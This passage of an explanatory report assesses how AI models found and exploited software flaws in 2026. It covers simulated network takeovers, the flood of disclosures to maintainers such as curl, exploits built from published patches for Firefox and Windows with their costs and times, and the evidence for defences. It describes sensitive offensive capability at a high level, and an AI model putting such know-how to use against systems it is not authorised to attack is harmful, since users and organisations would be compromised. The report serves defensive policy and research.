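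Mythos Preview also fell short against a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers apart when they share hardware. It found a flaw through which one customer's machine could corrupt the memory of the host computer and probably crash it, but it could not turn the flaw into a working exploit. Both failures date from April 2026, so they don't show that later models would fail too.

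### An attack on a simulated company network

An intruder in a company's network usually has to move through several machines before reaching anything valuable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI systems on this with "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network where a full attack takes 32 steps.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, taking over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with about 16 for Opus 4.6, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*.

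AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the network in 6 of 10 attempts. The first version and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could explain part of the rise from 3 to 6. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system, gives stronger evidence of progress. The newer version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, after every previous model had failed.

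These simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the tests cannot show which models a real company would catch. A company might notice the intruder at step 5 and disconnect the machine, or it might notice nothing for months. The Decoder reported that AISI is building harder versions with active defences.

### Tests with known flaws

Benchmarks built from known flaws let researchers count how many a system misses, which they can't do when it searches real software for unknown flaws. But these benchmarks often make the work easier. Some describe the flaw to the agent or give it the error report from a crash, which can name the faulty function. Others give it a single prepared entry point into the program, so it can succeed by altering input much as a fuzzer does. Agents may also remember published material about the flaws. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos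 Preview to exploit known Linux flaws, it sometimes referred to published instructions for the same flaws.

In *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove some of this help. They collected 344 known flaws from the Linux kernel and the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. For each flaw, an agent had to search millions of lines of code and write an input that triggered it. The researchers ran that input on the vulnerable, fixed and latest versions of the software. A language model then judged whether the input had triggered the right flaw, because simple rules rejected some valid answers.

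GPT-5.5 solved 58% of the tasks, about 200 of the 344, and the open-weight model GLM-5 solved only 13 tasks. Even the best system missed about two in five flaws known to exist. Opus 4.6 often ran out of time but solved most of the tasks it finished, so its score depends partly on the time limit. An open-ended search may miss more flaws, though an agent searching freely can also settle for whichever flaw it finds first. The agents also came across three flaws outside the test set. Google paid a $20,000 reward for one of them, a way around a browser sandbox.

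### Was Mythos Preview exceptional?

The security expert Bruce Schneier disputes Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview as a watershed for security. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published on Schneier on Security, he rejects the widespread belief that the model finds flaws better than other models do, and he objects that Anthropic has withheld the details outsiders would need to check its claims.

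Tests by the security company Forescout give this view some support. In 2025, Forescout reported that models needed substantial guidance to write exploits, even though its flaw-finding tests used snippets of only about 350 lines. A year later, all the models it tested could complete its vulnerability research tasks and half could write working exploits on their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*. The open-weight model DeepSeek 3.2 completed the basic tasks for less than $0.70 in total. Forescout also used available models and an open-source scaffold to find four zero-days in OpenNDS, a program that manages access to public Wi-Fi networks. One was in code that Forescout's analysts had already examined by hand.

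The sceptics are right that AI systems were finding vulnerabilities before Mythos Preview. Agents had reached A4 with expert precision months earlier, and Carlini and colleagues themselves call public models "extremely competent" at finding vulnerabilities. They say the main difference is in exploitation, where Opus 4.6 had a success rate near zero. Forescout concedes that the public models may not match Mythos Preview in scale, speed and quality.

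There is also some evidence that Mythos Preview is better at finding vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, reported 2,000 bugs and considered the model's rate of false alarms better than human testers'. But neither comparison holds effort constant. A company that joins a prominent project may assign more staff to it, run the model for longer and search code that nobody had examined recently. A fair test would give each model the same code, scaffold and budget. The OSS-Fuzz ladder comes closest to doing this, but it is Anthropic's own test.

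The government testers took a middle position. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Mythos Preview had a large lead in exploitation in April, but the lead did not last long. GPT-5.5 soon matched its first result on the simulated network. By September, in Anthropic's own comparison, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 wrote complete browser exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview.

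### The work that people still do

At A4, a person still decides what to search. Anthropic's staff chose the open-source projects to scan, built the scaffold and paid for the runs. This work requires little expertise in finding flaws. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening to find a way to take over a program remotely, and had a complete working exploit the next morning.

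People do far more after the search than during it. Besides confirming each finding, Anthropic's reviewers reassess its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed report for the maintainer. Some maintainers have asked to skip this review, and by May 2026 Anthropic had sent them 1,129 unchecked findings. Human review determines how quickly the rest are reported. Five months into the project, Garrity counted 26,153 findings, only about a tenth of which had reached the public ledger.

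People also took part in some of the most striking exploits. Mythos Preview found the flaws in several browsers and wrote the first stage of the attacks by itself, and the researchers then worked with it to make the attacks more serious. One resulting web page could write directly to the core of a visitor's operating system, which is evidence of what the model can do with expert help.

The researchers spent several days checking two Linux exploits that the model had written entirely on its own and working out how they functioned. They were very confident that the exploits worked, because running them gave full control of the machine, but less sure that they had understood them correctly.

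## Can software maintainers fix flaws as fast as machines find them?

Every real flaw an agent reports becomes work for a maintainer. In 2026 the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled. When maintainers fixed a flaw, they took about as long as before, but they left most of the flaws reported in bulk unfixed.

### More disclosures, and more serious ones

New CVE records for the first ten months of the year rose from 39,638 in 2025 to 89,749 in 2026. Lbath and colleagues found that the monthly count also rose during 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Six of the organisations that issue records accounted for two thirds of the growth: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft. Companies and projects issued 2.8 times as many records for their own software as a year earlier, while third parties such as bug bounty programmes issued 1.6 times as many. The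 researchers infer that code owners have gained the most from AI discovery of vulnerabilities so far.

The share of records rated critical or high rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. With the mix of issuers held constant, it rose from 38% in 2023 to 46% in 2025 and then to 57%, so a change in who issues records doesn't explain the increase. The share was already rising before the surge, but it rose faster in 2026.

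Severe flaws that had survived for at least ten years also came to light more often, with 6 to 11 times as many per month from July to October 2026 as in 2025. Most of this increase reflected the general rise in records, and the share of old flaws grew by only 6 to 9 percentage points. Lbath and colleagues could date most flaws in the Linux kernel but only 2 to 3% of those elsewhere, so the pattern may not hold for all software.

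The 2026 records credit 10,326 different finders, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to finders who had never received one before. That share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025, when it was 51%. Public AI models are an obvious explanation, since they help people without long training find real flaws. However, only 43% of the records name a finder, and an experienced researcher who adopts a new name counts as a newcomer.

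All of this fits the arrival of AI agents, but the records can't prove that agents caused it. Only 2,290 records from the first ten months of 2026, or 2.4 to 2.8% of each quarter's total, name an AI system as the finder, up from 268 in 2025. The true share is presumably higher, because records usually credit the person or team that reported the flaw and leave out the tools they used. Nobody knows how much higher, and some practitioners argue that other causes contributed to the surge. The severity ratings don't settle the question either, because records that name an AI system had about the same share of serious flaws as other records from the same issuers. AI may also have found many of the flaws in those other records, or something else may have pushed the ratings up.

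### Fix rates depend on how a report arrives

Lbath and colleagues also compared how many reports led to a fix in different programmes. These included Syzbot, an automated system that fuzzes the Linux kernel, and Patch the Planet, a programme of the security firm Trail of Bits.

| How reports reach the maintainer | Programme | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the project's own workflow | OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days (2021) | 23,907 | 71% |
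| As a small, selected set | Project Zero (2019 to 2021) | 376 | 93% |
| As a small, selected set | Big Sleep (by October 2026) | 87 | 94% |
| As a small, selected set | FuzzingBrain (by February 2026) | 62 | 58% |
| In bulk | Syzbot, within 90 days (2019 to 2023) | 8,387 | 26% |
| In bulk | Patch the Planet (by November 2026) | 2,118 | 24% |
| In bulk | Anthropic, after review by a security firm (by November 2026) | 1,871 | 25% |
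| In bulk | Anthropic, sent directly (by November 2026) | 3,216 | 5% |
| In bulk | XBOW on HackerOne (by June 2025) | 1,060 | 12% |

The programmes behind Big Sleep's 94% and the 5% for Anthropic's direct reports differ in much more than the reporting route, so the route may not explain the whole gap. Some of the percentages count fixes made within 90 days of each report. Others count all fixes up to a certain date, so they include flaws that maintainers had only a week to fix. Unreviewed reports also include mistaken ones, which need no fix.

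Severity matters too. In November 2026, an Anthropic scanning service that the curl project had joined sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. A busy team can reasonably leave such reports for later. To isolate the effect of the route, someone would have to randomly assign similar findings to the routes and wait equally long for each.

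A low percentage can still represent many repairs. Anthropic's two routes together led to 629 fixes, more than seven times Big Sleep's 82, but left about 4,460 reports open. Syzbot's 26% dates from before language models were finding flaws, so maintainers were already struggling with bulk reports when these came only from fuzzers.

### Why the time to fix has hardly changed

The Zero Day Initiative, a disclosure programme of the security company Trend Micro, gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw. Lbath and colleagues examined 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time to release a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The latest quarter has the highest median of the series, 148 days, but its data cover only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws. Chrome's developers have become slightly faster, fixing flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 50 days from 2020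 to 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. When a report named an AI system as the finder, they took 16 to 26 days.

These medians cover only flaws that somebody fixed, so they can stay flat while a backlog grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project's volunteers can fix 10 flaws a month and used to receive 8 reports a month. Then agents start to scan the code, and 25 real reports arrive each month. The backlog grows by 15 a month and reaches 180 after a year, when the volunteers have fixed 120 of 300 reports, or 40%. If they take the most serious reports first and finish each within three months, their median time to fix doesn't change, because it excludes the 180 waiting reports. A tool that doubled the volunteers' speed would slow the backlog's growth to 5 reports a month.

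The advisories in the Zero Day Initiative sample also never credit an AI system, so they are better evidence that ordinary repairs have not slowed down than that vendors can keep up with everything AI systems find.

### How curl's problem changed

At curl, the first problem was false reports. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were worthless AI-generated text and that only about 5% of all submissions described real vulnerabilities. Each report took three or four members of the seven-person security team half an hour to three hours each, and some members had perhaps three hours a week for curl. At those rates, the team spent 30 to 240 person-hours reviewing submissions for each real vulnerability reported.

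The curl project had run a bug bounty since 2019 and had paid over $90,000 for 81 real vulnerabilities. Stenberg suspected that the money attracted people who asked a chatbot random questions and submitted the answers. He considered charging a fee for each report, but thought that would be hostile for an open project. Instead, curl stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026, as he announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

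Some AI reports were already good in 2025. Google's Big Sleep reported a real vulnerability that August, which *A new breed of analyzers* (Stenberg, 2025) treats as the start of a change. A batch of AI-generated reports in September led to 50 fixes, according to etn.se, all for problems that the team's regular analysis tools had missed.

By spring 2026, good reports had become the main burden. Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quotes Stenberg as saying that the project received more than one report a day in May, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that he was working longer hours than ever before. More reports were accurate, but many described things that didn't endanger anyone. In one week in April, the team received seven reports and confirmed one as a vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*.

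Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that 22 vulnerabilities were awaiting the next curl release in early October. The team rated one of them high, a rating it had given only twice since 2021. The maintainers had accepted no vulnerability reports in July and had used the month to rest and review contributions they had put aside. No emergency interrupted them, though Stenberg could not yet tell whether attackers had benefited from the break.

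Stenberg wrote in October that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. Hundreds of reports had reached curl within a few months, and every one involved AI to some extent. If other projects have had a similar experience, the 2.4 to 2.8% of CVE records that name an AI system capture only a small part of AI's use. By November, the curl team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as the bounty had produced in about six years.

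### Can AI repair what it finds?

Repair could speed up in the same way as discovery. Google's CodeMender tests whether each patch removes the cause of the flaw without breaking anything else, and forwards only the patches that pass. Lbath and colleagues report that Linux maintainers accepted every backport (a fix adapted to an older release) submitted from the agent PortGPT, and that maintainers merged 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet.

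The most extensive figures come from OpenAI's Defense Factory, whose agents find flaws, confirm them, identify the responsible team and write the fixes. *The defender's window is closing* describes how OpenAI used it on the company's own systems. Agents wrote all the fixes, and engineers later undid 0.53% of them. OpenAI doesn't publish the total, but that rate implies at least 187 fixes.

OpenAI still assigned more than 250 people to review samples of the findings, correct the agents' severity ratings and work out who owned faulty code when this was unclear. The agents identified 37% of the findings as duplicates. They reproduced 19.5% in running software, and only 0.81% proved false after this step. The team also found that some fixes had been added to the code but had not yet reached all the machines that needed them. A large company can assign people to these problems, and it controls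 both the code and the machines. Mozilla, Google's Chrome team and Microsoft have likewise shipped many times more fixes after scanning their own code. A volunteer project can use the same agents but may have no one to review their output.

Review matters because a patch can pass every test and still be wrong. Suppose the image viewer from the earlier example crashes when a picture is too wide, and the agent adds a check that rejects very wide pictures. The file used to demonstrate the flaw no longer crashes the viewer, and all the old tests pass. But the viewer handles height with the same faulty arithmetic, so a very tall picture still crashes it. The new limit may also reject legitimate panoramas, which the tests never included.

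More seriously, one of the 45 reports that Anthropic's service sent to curl described correct code as flawed and proposed a change that would have introduced the very vulnerability it warned about. Lbath and colleagues also cite a 2026 report from the password-manager company 1Password; the report's title describes many AI patches for complex flaws as "fix-like artifacts with embedded defects". Human fixes fail too (about 7% in the older study mentioned earlier), so AI patches don't have to be perfect to be useful. But a second AI model can't yet check them reliably. On a benchmark of real fixes, an AI judge disagreed with a careful human reader in 15% of cases.

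### Will the flaws run out?

Some practitioners expect the backlog to be temporary because the surge in newly found flaws will end once AI systems have searched the existing code. Whether they are right depends largely on how many flaws there are. Fixing 40 serious flaws makes an attacker's search much harder if a program contains 50, but makes almost no difference if it contains 50,000, because the attacker will probably find a different one. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls these two possibilities "sparse" and "plentiful".

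Studies from before the AI era differ on whether mature software runs out of flaws to find. One from 2005 found no clear sign that it does, while another from 2006 found that fewer flaws were being discovered in OpenBSD after years of audits. Yet in 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. The earlier decline may therefore have shown only that auditors were running out of flaws they could find with the methods of the time.

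In a July 2026 post that Lbath and colleagues cite, the engineer Alex Gaynor argues that fixing flaws one by one will not end the surge. Developers keep changing their software, and each change can bring in new flaws. The curl project, for example, merges about 11 changes a day. The usual alternative is to prevent whole classes of flaws, above all by writing software in memory-safe languages such as Rust, which rule out most memory errors. Stenberg calculates that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented 14 of the 81 curl vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026, or 17%. The benefit would be greater for software where memory errors make up a larger share of flaws.

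*Approaching zero bugs* (Stenberg, 2026) proposes judging whether a project is running out of flaws by the age of the ones it fixes. If the tools can find nearly everything, maintainers should soon be fixing only recent mistakes. The public records show no sign of this, because severe flaws more than ten years old are still being found in growing numbers. But the first months of a successful clean-up would look the same, since the old flaws have to be found before they can run out. The test will become more informative when the number of reports stops growing.

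Anthropic expects defenders to eventually have the advantage over attackers, because the models that find flaws in old software can also help developers write new software with far fewer. Defenders can search their code before they release it, and they often get the newest models first, but they have to fix every serious flaw because an attacker needs only one. Anthropic has donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, but it also sells the models that defenders would use, so it has a commercial interest in this forecast. The evidence so far supports the forecast better for companies that scan and repair their own code than for projects that receive thousands of reports from outside.

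Even a temporary surge could last for years. Lbath and colleagues describe a scenario, based partly on what happened after fuzzing was introduced, in which AI-credited findings peak and then halve every 10 to 24 months. At the slower rate, the volume of findings would still be a quarter of its maximum four years after the peak.

### When several people find the same flaw

While a report waits in a backlog, somebody else may find the same flaw. The older estimate of 5.7% a year implies a risk of about 1.4% over 90 days. Nobody has measured the current rate, but if it had risen to 50% a year, the risk would be about 16% over 90 days and 5.5% over 30 days. A shorter deadline would remove much of the added risk, but it would also give maintainers less time.

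Three parties reported the same PHP flaw in autumn 2026. When Amazon's threat intelligence team detected the first attempts to exploit it, the maintainers already knew about the flaw but users did not, so users had no particular reason to take precautions.

Project Zero and Anthropic will cut their deadlines to 30 days for at least some flaws, much less than the median of 96 to 119 days at the Zero Day Initiative. If vendors keep their present pace, many details will become public before a fix exists, and attackers will be able to use them. But vendors might speed up. Some probably plan around the Zero Day Initiative's 120-day limit, and Chrome's figures suggest that a well-staffed team could come close to 30 days. Speeding up is harder for volunteers. The curl release before October's came 70 days after the previous one, so even a fix finished on the first day of that gap could have waited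 more than two months to reach users in a normal release.

Since 26 October 2026, curl has handled reports of low and medium severity in public from the start. Stenberg made this change because of the workload, and he hopes outsiders will help assess the reports and check the fixes. He accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to use these flaws. Over 90% of submissions in recent years were rated below high severity, so only a small share of reports is now kept private. For the serious flaw it fixed in October, the team kept the details private and moved the whole release forward by a few weeks.

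## How quickly can a published fix be turned into an attack, and what limits the damage?

A patch protects the machines that install it, but it also gives attackers information they can use against machines that haven't. In 2026 tests, AI models turned published fixes into working exploits within hours or days, a job that used to take specialists weeks. Records of real attacks do not show a clear speed-up so far.

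### Why a patch reveals the flaw it removes

A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so anyone who compares the old version with the new one can see where the fault was. Security researchers call this comparison patch diffing. Suppose an update to the image viewer from the earlier examples adds one line that rejects pictures more than 10,000 pixels wide. Even if the developers never mentioned security, an attacker can guess from that line that wider pictures caused trouble, make one, and open it in the old version to see what happens.

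Attackers can often start work on an exploit before users can install the fix, because open-source projects usually add a fix to their public code before releasing the updated program. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) report a median wait of 19 days for a set of Firefox fixes, which they consider fast by industry standards. Microsoft does not publish Windows source code, so attackers have to compare the compiled programs from before and after a fix, which takes more skill.

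Developers can withhold some of the details an attacker could use. Mozilla ordinarily keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who update late, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). But the changed code is public, and an attacker with enough skill can build an attack from that alone.

Few people had that skill, which gave users time to update. WannaCry, which locked files on computers worldwide in 2017, came 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used. In 2023, a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in widely used network equipment, appeared about two weeks after the fix. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 n-day vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit.

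### Experiments with published fixes

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory errors in the Linux kernel from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and tried to write an exploit for each that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine. More than half of these attempts succeeded, so the model exploited at least 21 of the 100 flaws. The researchers described two exploits in detail. One cost under $1,000 and took half a day, and the other cost under $2,000 and took less than a day.

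This test provides little evidence of how quickly a model can exploit a fresh patch. The fixes were more than a year old, and the model could use published instructions for some of them. The two exploits also needed a permission that most well-protected machines disable.

In June, Xiao and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested the step from patch to exploit more directly. They chose 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine and gave each model the changed code, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The models had no internet access and saw nothing from Mozilla's private bug reports. The researchers also removed the developers' test for each flaw, which could have shown how to trigger it. A model first had to find an input that crashed the old engine but not the new one, then turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret from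 a file normally closed to JavaScript programs.

The second half of the study used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel from January and February 2026, later than any tested model's training data. The models received what an attacker would have on the day of the update: the old and new compiled programs, Microsoft's brief notice about the flaw, and the output of standard tools for analysing such programs. A full exploit had to give an ordinary account complete control of the computer.

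| Task | Patches | Opus 4.8 succeeded | Mythos Preview succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash Firefox's JavaScript engine | 18 | 11 | 14 |
| Exploit the engine | 18 | 2 | 8 |
| Crash Windows | 21 | 15 | 18 |
| Take full control of Windows | 21 | 0 | 8 |

Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The repaired Firefox came out 18 days after the fix for that first flaw became public. The model produced its first Windows crash in 31 minutes and all 18 in less than six hours, at a cost of about $2,200. The eight full Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. These times count the fastest of three attempts at each flaw and assume the model worked on all the flaws at once, so working on them one after another would take longer.

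Success also depended heavily on the flaw. Given 50 attempts at each of the 18 Firefox patches, Mythos Preview produced a crash every time for seven of them. Opus 4.8 was that reliable on only one.

The experiment left out some of an attacker's work. The JavaScript engine ran outside the browser, without its sandbox, and the Windows flaws are useful only to someone who already has an account on the machine. An attacker would also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The best model exploited fewer than half of the patches in either set, so the results don't fully support Xiao and colleagues' claim that one person can now turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon.

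In October 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI tried a harder version of the task with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. The researchers gave the model a Firefox release and the public code changes made since then. The model had to work out which changes were security fixes and also get past the sandbox. It succeeded against six releases at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Visiting a web page was enough for the resulting exploits to read any file on a person's computer. The exploits took between 12 and 48 hours to build and covered every release from 17 September to 26 October, according to the Russian-language article *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026).

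Besides the flaws revealed by published fixes, all six exploits used an unpublished flaw to escape the sandbox. The model discovered this flaw afresh each time. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. If Mozilla had found and fixed it earlier, none of the six exploits would have worked as built, though the model might have found another way out. Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* adds that the tests took place in a specially prepared environment and that not just any user could repeat them.

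Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on a similar attack on Chrome, which failed. Yet Anthropic reported that a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, had produced a Chrome exploit by combining a recently disclosed flaw with another known one. This took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The two results are compatible because Anthropic's exploit used flaws that were already public, so it probably threatens only people who run an older Chrome, while Epoch AI was looking for a way into up-to-date copies.

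### Have real attacks become faster?

If attackers use AI systems this way, the time between disclosure and the first attack should be shrinking. Some measurements show a large drop, but others show none.

Google's Mandiant estimates the time from a patch to the first attack. The Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks exploited flaws, counts from public disclosure; its figures here come from Geenens (2026), *AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws for which it has reliable evidence of an attack, and Lbath and colleagues measured the time from each flaw's CVE record to its listing there. They also report VulnCheck's finding on the share of flaws that attackers exploit by the day of disclosure.

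| Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Mean time from patch to first observed attack | 63 days in 2018 and 2019, 5 days in 2023, an estimated −7 days in 2025 |
| Zero Day Clock | Mean time from disclosure to first detected attack | Almost two months in 2024, 21.5 days in 2025, −8 hours in July 2026 |
| CISA's catalogue | Median time from CVE record to listing, for flaws listed within 90 days | 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 |
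| VulnCheck | Share exploited by the day of disclosure | No change |

Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between a mean and a median. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers first exploited five flaws 0, 1, 1, 2 and 311 days after disclosure. The mean delay is 63 days, and the median, or middle value, is 1 day. Suppose that a few years later the delays for five new flaws are −30, −10, 1, 2 and 3 days, where a minus sign means that the attack came before disclosure. The mean is now −6.8 days, close to Mandiant's estimate for 2025, but the median, which reflects the typical delay, is still 1 day. The mean fell by about 70 days because the second group includes two very early attacks and no very late one.

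Negative delays are also poor evidence of how quickly attackers turn patches into attacks. Nobody can build an attack from a patch that does not exist yet, so an attack seven days before the patch must have used a zero-day. A mean below zero therefore shows that zero-day attacks strongly affect the average, not that attackers have become quicker at studying fixes.

Geenens, who works for the security company Radware, concludes that defenders had no time left to patch by July 2026. He writes that a negative mean indicates that most of the tracked flaws were zero-days, but the mean in the invented example is negative even though only two of the five delays are. The project's separate count, in which more than 80% of exploited flaws were zero-days, is better evidence. Lbath and colleagues found that CISA had listed only 24 to 30% of each year's entries on or before the day of the CVE record,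 with no trend.

CISA's dates have weaknesses too. They show when the agency listed a flaw, which may be days or weeks after the first attack, so they miss some zero-days and can't reveal a change of a few hours. The median also leaves out flaws listed after more than 90 days. If AI systems helped attackers exploit a flaw after one month instead of six, that flaw would now be counted and might raise the median.

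Most of the decline Mandiant measured came too early for AI to explain it. The mean had already fallen from 63 to 5 days by 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software. In 2026, public exploit code appeared a median of 5 days after the CVE record, later than the 1 to 2 days seen from 2020 to 2025.

The records therefore are not good evidence that AI has shortened the usual delay, though they don't rule it out. Lbath and colleagues suggest that attackers may not yet use these systems on a large scale, or may use them in ways that the catalogues miss. If exploits become easier to produce, attackers might also use more flaws instead of using each one sooner, which a median delay would not show.

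### Slow installation

Many organisations take longer to install a patch than a model takes to exploit the flaw it fixes. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding by the telecommunications company Verizon that organisations had fully remediated only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. Attackers were already using these flaws, so fixing them should have been most urgent. Medium-sized companies take an average of 56 days to remove exposures, according to an article in TechInformed by an engineer at the security company Intruder.

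Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that installs updates across an organisation's computers, is much faster. It typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of enrolled devices. But many updates take effect only after a restart, which the service does not force until day 11. Mythos Preview would have finished the eight Windows exploits from Anthropic's test well before then.

Industrial control systems and medical devices are harder to update. A factory may have to wait for a scheduled maintenance day to stop its machines, and a hospital may have to wait for the manufacturer to approve the new software. Attackers used to have little reason to study flaws in some of the rarer equipment, but more of these devices become worth attacking if an exploit costs a few thousand dollars or less.

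Automatic updates speed up patching, but not enough to beat an exploit that is ready within a day. In older research covering 8.4 million vulnerable machines, programs that updated themselves silently took 27 days to patch half of the machines, about a third less time than the 41 days for programs that relied on their users. Firefox downloads updates in the background, but a user who leaves the browser open for a month keeps running the old version.

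### The evidence for software defences

Some machines will always be out of date, so defenders also need software with fewer flaws and ways to limit what an intruder gains from each flaw. Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 proposed measures. The top grade required evidence that a measure had improved security in large-scale use, confirmed by a second organisation or over several years. That evidence could not come solely from a company that sells the measure. Memory-safe languages were the only measure to earn the top grade.

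In Android, Google's operating system for phones, the share of vulnerabilities that were memory errors fell over several years, from 76% in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025, as developers wrote more of the new code in memory-safe languages. A share can also fall because other kinds of flaw become more common, so these percentages alone do not show how many memory errors disappeared.

Old code is the main difficulty in moving to memory-safe languages. Firefox's developers use Rust, a memory-safe language, but Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that they cannot stop everything else to rewrite decades of C++ code, and that Rust prevents only certain classes of flaw. Even a program written in a memory-safe language may contain sections that handle memory directly. Mythos Preview found a memory error in such a section of a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language.

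Another approach is to reduce the attack surface, the part of a system that an outsider can reach. In one line of research, engineers built operating system kernels with only the functions that a particular machine needed, which removed 50 to 85% of the attack surface. In OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, one company used a language model to remove a fifth of the code that strangers could reach before logging in. Lbath and colleagues rate this evidence as moderate. It measures how much code was removed, and the flaws may be in the code that remains. However, once an unneeded function is removed, it no longer requires urgent patches.

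Compartmentalization divides a program into sections with barriers between them, as a browser sandbox does, so that a flaw in one section does not give access to the others. Chrome goes further with Site Isolation, which runs each website in a separate process so that a malicious page cannot easily read data from a bank's page in the next tab. Site Isolation covers 94 flaws of this kind reported between 2014 and 2018, and new reports fell from nine to two in six months. Lbath and colleagues again rate the evidence as moderate, because it has not been confirmed by a second organisation or over several years. Epoch AI's experiment gives some further support, since GLM 5.3 could not escape Firefox's sandbox using only the published fixes. It did find the second flaw it needed, so the sandbox made the attack harder but did not stop it.

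Experts recommend least privilege, but its effect has not been measured. Results for intrusion detection with language models are mixed. One vendor reports that 80% of its system's alerts over 120 days were correct. In a separate test scenario, an AI system that sorted alerts missed at least 40.4% of those about real attacks.

None of the studies behind these grades tested a defence against an AI-driven attacker. Android's figures, for example, come from flaws found mostly by people and fuzzers, and the update study measured how fast patches spread but not how fast exploits arrived. The benefit of memory-safe languages should carry over to AI-driven attacks, because no attacker can exploit a memory error that does not exist. Whether the benefit carries over is less certain for barriers that an attacker can defeat with enough work.

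*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) tested defences that leave a flaw in place but make it harder to exploit. Heelan built agents on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and asked them to exploit a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript, with several modern protections switched on. The agents wrote more than 40 exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four. The test covered only one program, and large browsers and operating systems have further layers of defence. But protections that work mainly by making an attack tedious for a human expert may be less effective against an agent that can keep trying cheaply.

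### Preparing for many urgent updates

In May 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned businesses to prepare for a "patch wave" of urgent software updates, TechInformed reports. It also urged them to deal with their technical debt, the unresolved problems in their systems. A company that still runs an unsupported program, for instance, may be unable to install any fix when one becomes urgent, so it has to replace the program beforehand.

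Lbath and colleagues advise organisations to install updates by default and to measure how long this takes. They also recommend that companies accept automatic updates to outside components in their own software once the updates pass the companies' tests. In one study, projects accepted 65% of automated security updates, and 3% stopped the program from building. The risk of breaking something is therefore modest, and a company can weigh it against the risk of waiting.

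The ratings companies use to decide which patches to install first may be less reliable than before. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's test as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview caused a crash with 13 of those 14, and it gained full control through one with the lowest rating. A crash is not yet a full exploit, so the ratings may still separate easier flaws from harder ones. But postponing every patch for an "unlikely" flaw for months is now riskier.

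Software makers can shorten the time between a fix becoming public and users being able to install it. Mozilla now releases Firefox's small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. An attacker who builds an exploit in one or two days could still use it before the next update, but for much less time than under a monthly schedule. Epoch AI also advises developers not to publish several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. For systems that can't be updated, government guidance recommends isolating them from other networks, but no study has measured how much protection this gives.

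## Are attackers already using AI systems that work on their own?

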